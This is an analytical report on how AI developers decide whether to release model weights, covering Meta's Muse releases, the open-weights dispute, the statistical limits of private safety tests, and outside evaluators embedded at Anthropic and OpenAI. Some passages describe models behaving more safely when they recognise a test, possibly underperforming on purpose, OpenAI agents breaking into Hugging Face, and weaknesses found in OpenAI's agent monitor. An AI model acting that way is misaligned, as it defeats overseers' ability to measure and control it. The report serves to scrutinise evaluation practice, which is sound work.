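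The safeguards also depend on Anthropic's servers, so anyone who downloaded Fable 5's weights would get roughly what Anthropic restricts as Mythos 5.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta's decisions are easier to compare, because it has published the weights of some models and withheld others. It built its reputation for openness on Llama, starting in 2023. In 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business.

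Zuckerberg was more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025) recalls his earlier argument about revenue. Zuckerberg's new reason concerned future models and was not based on a test result.

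Meta also had a commercial reason to change course, since its Llama 4 models had fallen well behind the competition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned to open versions of its next models after keeping some parts proprietary and checking that they didn't add new levels of risk. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios saw this as a hedge that would keep Meta open enough to attract developers while keeping closed the models that gave it an advantage.

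Two days later Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Next Web (2026) gave a commercial explanation, which is that publishing models gives up the advantage of keeping technical advances private while rivals try to close a capability gap.

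One of Meta's test results could have justified keeping Muse Spark's weights closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states that testers could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. They rated this version "high risk" under Meta's own framework. Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring suspicious users over time. The last two safeguards work only while Meta runs the model.

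Those findings are a stronger argument for withholding the weights than Zuckerberg's general warning. But in the report's summary, Meta uses them to explain why it could launch the model in its own app and doesn't cite them as a reason for keeping the weights closed.

In August Zuckerberg argued again for openness in a 6,500-word essay. He told Axios that he worried more about the centralisation of AI than about any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of models that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, adds that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

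Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them. This could give someone outside the development team a way to stop a release. But Meta had already promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which would have made it awkward for the board to refuse.

On 12 October, Meta introduced the closed Muse Wonder series, its most capable models, which it offered through its API and coding service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. It had already released a newer closed version, Muse Spark 1.3, in September and wouldn't say whether it would release that version's weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

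Meta did cite test results when it published Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but people could already download the weights by then.

That report needs to explain how the open version stays below "high risk". Meta's tests of the original Muse Spark found a high risk before safeguards, and Meta can't monitor people who run the new model themselves. The only added protection the announcement mentions is more safety training, which users can remove. The model may still add little to the danger, since Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it behind the best Chinese open models, though he calls it the strongest American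 one by a wide margin.

Either profit or safety could explain why Meta opened an older model and kept its best one closed. The timing favours the commercial explanation. Six months before Muse Wonder came out, and so probably before Meta had tested it, Wang signalled that the largest models would stay closed. Meta also now sells access to its models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open weights cost the company nothing no longer holds.

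### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026).

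The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since criminals can break into them or misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, a failure at one of them also affects more people.

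The letter began with 25 signatories and grew to 77, according to PPC Land. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both keep their best models closed. Signing required little of them, because it doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Many other signatories have an interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run their own models.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused to sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals.

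Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI, which he points out it could do without publishing any weights. He is also concerned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue the wrong goals. For these risks, he considers open weights potentially more dangerous, because developers can't easily add safeguards to an open model, monitor its use or withdraw it. He proposes keeping advanced chips from China, stopping companies from copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

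He agrees with the signatories about access and competition. He disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and uses biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

The same test would still be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer can't count filters and account bans as protection. The difference in risk is real, but it means a rule covering everyone could help Anthropic against some of its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the dispute. Amodei's proposals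 on chips and copying would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics can make a good case that Anthropic's claims about Mythos are hype. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a commentator who accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The commentator complained that the company was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and that the role of humans in the model's discoveries was unclear. Anthropic was also moving toward a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, so it had good reason to want to appear far ahead of its rivals.

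Later events gave the critics more support. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on several tests, and its launch didn't lead to a disaster. Anthropic itself started selling a model of the same class after nine weeks. OpenAI had also withheld the largest GPT-2 in 2019 over dangers that its later monitoring didn't clearly confirm. Outsiders can't show that a developer's warning of catastrophe was wrong if the developer releases a similar model soon afterwards and never publishes a standard for either decision.

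The best reply is that the central claim about Mythos Preview has held up. AISI found a real advance, and Epoch AI found a large one in the skill that worried Anthropic most. The absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos Preview at building attacks. Fable 5 had safeguards, so its release is a poor test of what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without them. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model fit the trend given its larger size, but had still crossed a threshold that made Glasswing necessary.

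Anthropic had also predicted that similar abilities would soon spread. Less than five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests of how well models can build attacks. Outsiders can now directly study a model of roughly this strength. By early October, nobody had publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack, but software makers had by then spent months fixing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so conditions were safer for GLM-5.3's release than those Anthropic faced in April.

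The critics are right that Anthropic gave outsiders too little information to judge its decision, but later evidence doesn't support calling the danger invented. Some organisations accept restrictions on one model while opposing general limits on open weights. For example, Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were launch partners in Glasswing and among the first to sign the July letter.

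## Why a private result below a threshold can mislead

When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it announced that the model met its thresholds for release. Other developers similarly say that they tested their model and found it below the level they consider dangerous. A developer can make this claim honestly and still mislead readers, because the claim depends on where the developer set the threshold, how hard its testers tried, which version they tested and which results it published.

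An earlier Meta release shows several of these problems together, partly because Meta was open about them. In 2025, Meta published the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. *CWM* (2025), which introduced the model, places it within the "moderate" risk threshold of Meta's safety framework. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the tests behind that rating.

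### Thresholds that tests don't measure

Meta's framework defines its cyber thresholds by outcomes, such as a model being able to break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta tested Code World Model on hacking puzzles, practice machines and small vulnerable programs, and acknowledges that these tests don't measure performance in a realistic corporate network. Meta therefore had to judge what solving 10 of 40 puzzles implied about the model's ability to break into such a network. It reached its "moderate" rating mainly by noting that other open models did about as well or better.

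The framework doesn't specify which scores correspond to the outcome, so a reader could accept every score and still dispute the rating. The developer can also become more lenient without changing the framework's wording.

Some companies publish no thresholds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 7 of 13 developers disclosed the levels of risk that would change a release decision. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that did not, although DeepSeek has since set out its tiers. A written framework may not help much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one company's framework at 25% for its plans to monitor results and compare them with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI set thresholds in advance for gpt-oss but did not publish them.

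Developers have good reasons not to base the decision on a single score. A small change in a test can change the score a lot. With a 50% cut-off on the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 would have been classed as dangerous in the format OpenAI used but safe in SecureBio's harder one. A fixed cut-off also gives staff a target to train towards, and it leaves out evidence that has no score, such as what specialists noticed while red-teaming the model. Developers therefore prefer the kind of holistic judgement that OpenAI made about gpt-oss.

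This is a strong case against an automatic rule, but a developer could still publish the indicative set of worrying results that Reed and colleagues suggested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) draws a comparison with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to trials that researchers plan in advance and make large enough to detect harm.

### Weak attempts

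A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test set-up unless it explains how that ability was elicited. It cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version did.

Meta gave Code World Model ten attempts at each hacking challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt and only a command line and Python as tools. It did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption suits a closed model better than an open one, which one expert can retrain and share with everyone else. Meta also saw models describe how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps, and suspected that safety training was the cause.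 OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had already shown how much ability a model's refusals can hide.

In Meta's favour, its testers tried several prompts and reported the highest score in each area. They also found that attempts rarely succeeded after 15 minutes. Meta acknowledged that better tools might reveal more ability and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in later tests.

Even a generous test shows only the minimum a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests that let models generate more text, condense their earlier work and resubmit answers. It still describes the results as a conservative lower bound, because more elaborate methods might have raised the scores further.

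### What 60 failures show

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 independent attempts at a cyberattack and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If all 60 attempts in a private test fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 49 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 60 attempts are too few to show it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit after *n* trials without an event.

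| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes expected in 1,000 attempts at that rate | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | Almost zero |

In Meta's hardest hacking test, Code World Model made ten attempts at each of ten practice machines and never took full control of one. After ten failures on a single machine, a success rate of up to 26% on that machine is still plausible. Pooling all 100 attempts lowers the limit to 3%, but only if the machines were equally difficult. These percentages understate how convincing the failures are, though, because Meta told the model what kinds of flaws were present and gave it the answer whenever it failed an intermediate step.

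The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If all 60 fail because the model lacks a particular tool, they provide little more information than one failure would, and an attacker who adds the tool may succeed often. The 5% limit applies only to the prompts, tools and model version in the test.

Better elicitation can sharply raise a model's success rate on an attack with several stages. If a model completes each stage of a five-stage attack half the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts, and a test of 60 attempts has a 15% chance of recording no success. If an attacker retrains the model to complete each stage 80% of the time, the overall rate rises to 33%.

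#### Common and rare harms

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind by comparing two possible models, one of which produces harmful output twice as often as the other. If the worse model does so in 1% of trials, 138 clean trials double the odds that the developer has the safer one, and 458 multiply them by ten. If the worse model's rate is 0.1%, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, raises those odds by only about 30%. If its rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not double them.

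A clean benchmark is therefore good evidence about common failures, such as rude or mildly harmful answers, but poor evidence about rare catastrophic ones. Running more prompts is an inefficient way to fix this, and Kaur shows that it is better to use a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a team of specialists would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. When the harm rate is 0.1%, one failure by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure is only weak evidence. Developers could make a clean result more persuasive by showing that the same test detects a model they know to be dangerous.

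#### When failure doesn't erase progress

Many dangerous tasks are so long that models complete them too rarely for testers to measure a success rate. Testers therefore divide these tasks into steps, start the model at each step in turn, and record how often it succeeds. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all 40 attempts, ten at each of four steps.

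If every failure sends an agent back to the beginning of a four-step task, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, that number falls to 10, because it can retry each step until it succeeds instead of needing four successes in a row. If each step has a small success rate *p* and the agent makes *B* attempts in total, its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*^4 when it starts over after each failure and (*Bp*)^4/24 when it keeps its progress, which grows much faster as *B* rises.

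The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who can save the model's work and continue from there. The higher figure is more relevant to a live break-in, where a failure can undo all the attacker's progress. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the testers' prepared starting points were at least as favourable as those an agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which step-by-step tests underestimated how often agents completed the whole task.

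### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more safely in a test than in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". The easiest kind to study is verbalised awareness, which *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) defines as unprompted text in which a model mentions that someone is testing it.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. It also discusses a training method that OpenAI used to make models less deceptive. Covert behaviour became less common, but the models also became better at recognising their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

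Some open-weight models have acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, includes hazardous tasks that a safe model should refuse or handle differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. If this pattern holds outside the simulation, developers will underestimate how often such models act unsafely in real use.

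The difference doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model safer. The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and a model might refuse those anyway. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

Evaluation awareness matters most for loss of control, where testers want to know what a model tends to do by itself, and less for misuse, where they mainly need to know what it can do. But a model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test, and more attempts wouldn't reveal the ability if the model did badly every time.

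### A different version or a flattering comparison

A developer may test one version of a model and release another. In spring 2025, Meta's Llama 4 ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, but Willison recounts that the ranked version was not the one Meta had released. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could cause the same mismatch without meaning to mislead anyone, by continuing to train the model after testing it, so that the result applied only to an earlier, unreleased version.

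The choice of comparison can also make a result look more reassuring. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken one test in a harder format, which overstates the model's relative performance, but the overall picture is still very different from the one in Google's report.

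Meta compared Code World Model with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. These were reasonable choices for judging what an open release would add, although total risk can climb over a series of such comparisons. The tests were less informative. None of the four models took control of any practice machine, so that result couldn't show which was the most dangerous. Meta also left the models' safety training in place, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the challenge. That probably made gpt-oss-120b look weaker and so didn't help Meta's case. If Code World Model had been the more reluctant model, the same method would have hidden some of its risk.

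### Choosing which scores to publish

The clearest recent evidence on selective reporting also comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each opponent. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names.

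Some developers tested many versions privately, and the public saw a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the figure of 27.

Private testing can raise a score even if the versions are equally good. Votes are noisy, so some versions will score higher by chance, and a developer that publishes only the best score publishes one that is partly luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

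They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their figures conflict. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

The site's organisers, now called Arena, rejected much of the criticism. They replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. They said the simulated gain resulted from how much variation the researchers had chosen to assume. They estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points once the model had 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. They also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. Still, they promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once,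 they would label its score "provisional" until the released model received another 2,000 votes.

The difference between the identical copies could be chance, as the organisers say, but a developer that keeps only the higher score benefits from chance. The margins of error were about 21 points on each side. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is far below 100 but enough to pass several rivals. The organisers' estimate is lower partly because they assume more votes, which reduce the noise. Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

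A developer could use the same method to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, though the study doesn't show that any developer has selected its safety results this way, because Chatbot Arena measures popularity. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, so half of all test runs fall below it by chance. A developer that runs the test three times has an 88% chance of getting at least one result below the threshold. If it publishes only that result, readers will see a genuine score, and they could spot the problem only if the developer also disclosed how many times it had run the test. For this reason, Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score.

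### What developers' safety reports leave out

Readers usually lack the information to check for any of these problems. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure criteria, including ones about data, computing, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the criteria, since 55 of the 100 were new and several others were stricter.

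Only four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat a risk test. The table shows how the five open-weight developers in the index scored on disclosing risks and the measures they took to reduce them.

| Developer and model | Risk disclosures | Risk-reduction disclosures |
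|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% |

A company can publish a model's weights and still document its tests. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged only 30 out of 100 across the whole index. These scores cover models from the first half of 2025, and Meta has since published longer safety reports.

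Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer, for five safeguards that matter once people have the weights. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what happened when someone tampered with the model, and no developer reported a staged release. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it.

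Model cards are often vague even when they discuss safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found many general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of the test or the failures it revealed. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, but counting terms is a crude measure because a long disclaimer can score well.

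More detailed reports also have gaps. The STREAM standard for biology and chemistry tests has 28 criteria, not all of which apply to every test. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. Companies could improve quickly by copying one another, since more than two-thirds of the criteria the researchers assessed were wholly or partly met by at least one report. But a developer could complete such a checklist for a badly designed test. *Evaluation Cards* warns that companies may present complete paperwork as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

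### Whether silence is bad news

Economists have an argument for treating missing results as bad. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, people with private information reveal it because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Suppose four developers each test a model for danger and get scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, where a higher score is worse. If none of them publishes, readers assume the average, 50. The developers with 20 and 40 look better if they publish, so they do. Readers now know that the silent developers average 70, which gives the one with 60 a reason to publish too. Only the developer with 80 stays silent, and readers can infer that its score is the worst.

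*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises when this reasoning fails. One case is when disclosure has downsides for the developer. AI developers may fear helping attackers or competitors, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a company that reports risks could expose itself to lawsuits. A developer with a fairly good result may then decide that the risks of publishing it outweigh the benefits.

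The argument also fails when readers don't know whether the silent party has any information, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. The example could also include four developers that ran no test and whose models would average 50. If the developers with 60 and 80 stay silent, the six silent developers would average about 57. The developer with 60 now looks safer by saying nothing, because readers can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test.

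When the model card for an open-weight model contains no result for biological weapons, readers often can't tell whether the developer found something alarming, found nothing, or never looked. The developer could remove much of this uncertainty without publishing any scores by listing every dangerous-ability test it ran and the version of each. Readers would then know which results it was withholding and could ask why.

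## Outside reviewers who see the private evidence

A developer that won't publish its test results can still show them to an outside reviewer. Readers then get a second opinion on evidence they can't see. The value of that opinion depends on what the reviewer saw and when, who paid for the review, who could edit or delay the report, and whether a bad finding could have stopped the release.

### From reviewing a method to working inside the company

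In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss and gave its advice before OpenAI had any results for the model. The advice improved the tests, but METR couldn't say whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from them.

A reviewer can also read the developer's finished argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it shows METR material that it cuts from the public versions. In March, METR (2026) had such material when it reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it assessed both the argument and the cuts. These reviews can lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

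Reviewers who test the model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's scores. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods, and Thinking Machines Lab did something similar with Inkling. But the testers see only how the version they are given behaves in the time they have.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model misses too much. A model used inside the company can do damage long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model doesn't cover. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it would be a natural candidate for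 the work, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

In February and March 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

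After the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators working for METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a newsletter, reports that they took no payment and agreed in advance on seven questions to answer. OpenAI could redact their report of more than 90 pages, but the investigators said the company had cut nothing important to their conclusions. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

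### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. So it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

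Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

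Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release.

#### The October review

METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the announcement, but had started work under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

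The review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

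That endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. A more capable model could make the risk high even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed as good as they were in July. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the company's main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

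#### The November assessment

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

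METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. This fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

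Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would help others do the same.

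The redactions still matter because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A reader could reasonably accept METR's word on a clear result, but another expert might have interpreted this evidence differently, and no other expert outside the company can examine it. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

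METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

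The public sentence was accurate but omitted how close the figure was and how unsure the company felt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

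In both cases, the private evidence looked worse than the public account. Two reviews of one company's reports are too few to establish a general pattern. Anthropic invited the reviews that exposed these gaps, and other developers may have similar gaps that no reviewer has had the chance to find.

### The agreements at OpenAI

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the company's first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

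Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the fullest account of the terms of its access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

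OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can request redactions of non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It also gives an unredacted copy of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be the reviewers' best route to influencing a release, because OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

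Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. Apollo considers it essential to be able to explain the limits of its work publicly (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi blog, 2026). OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

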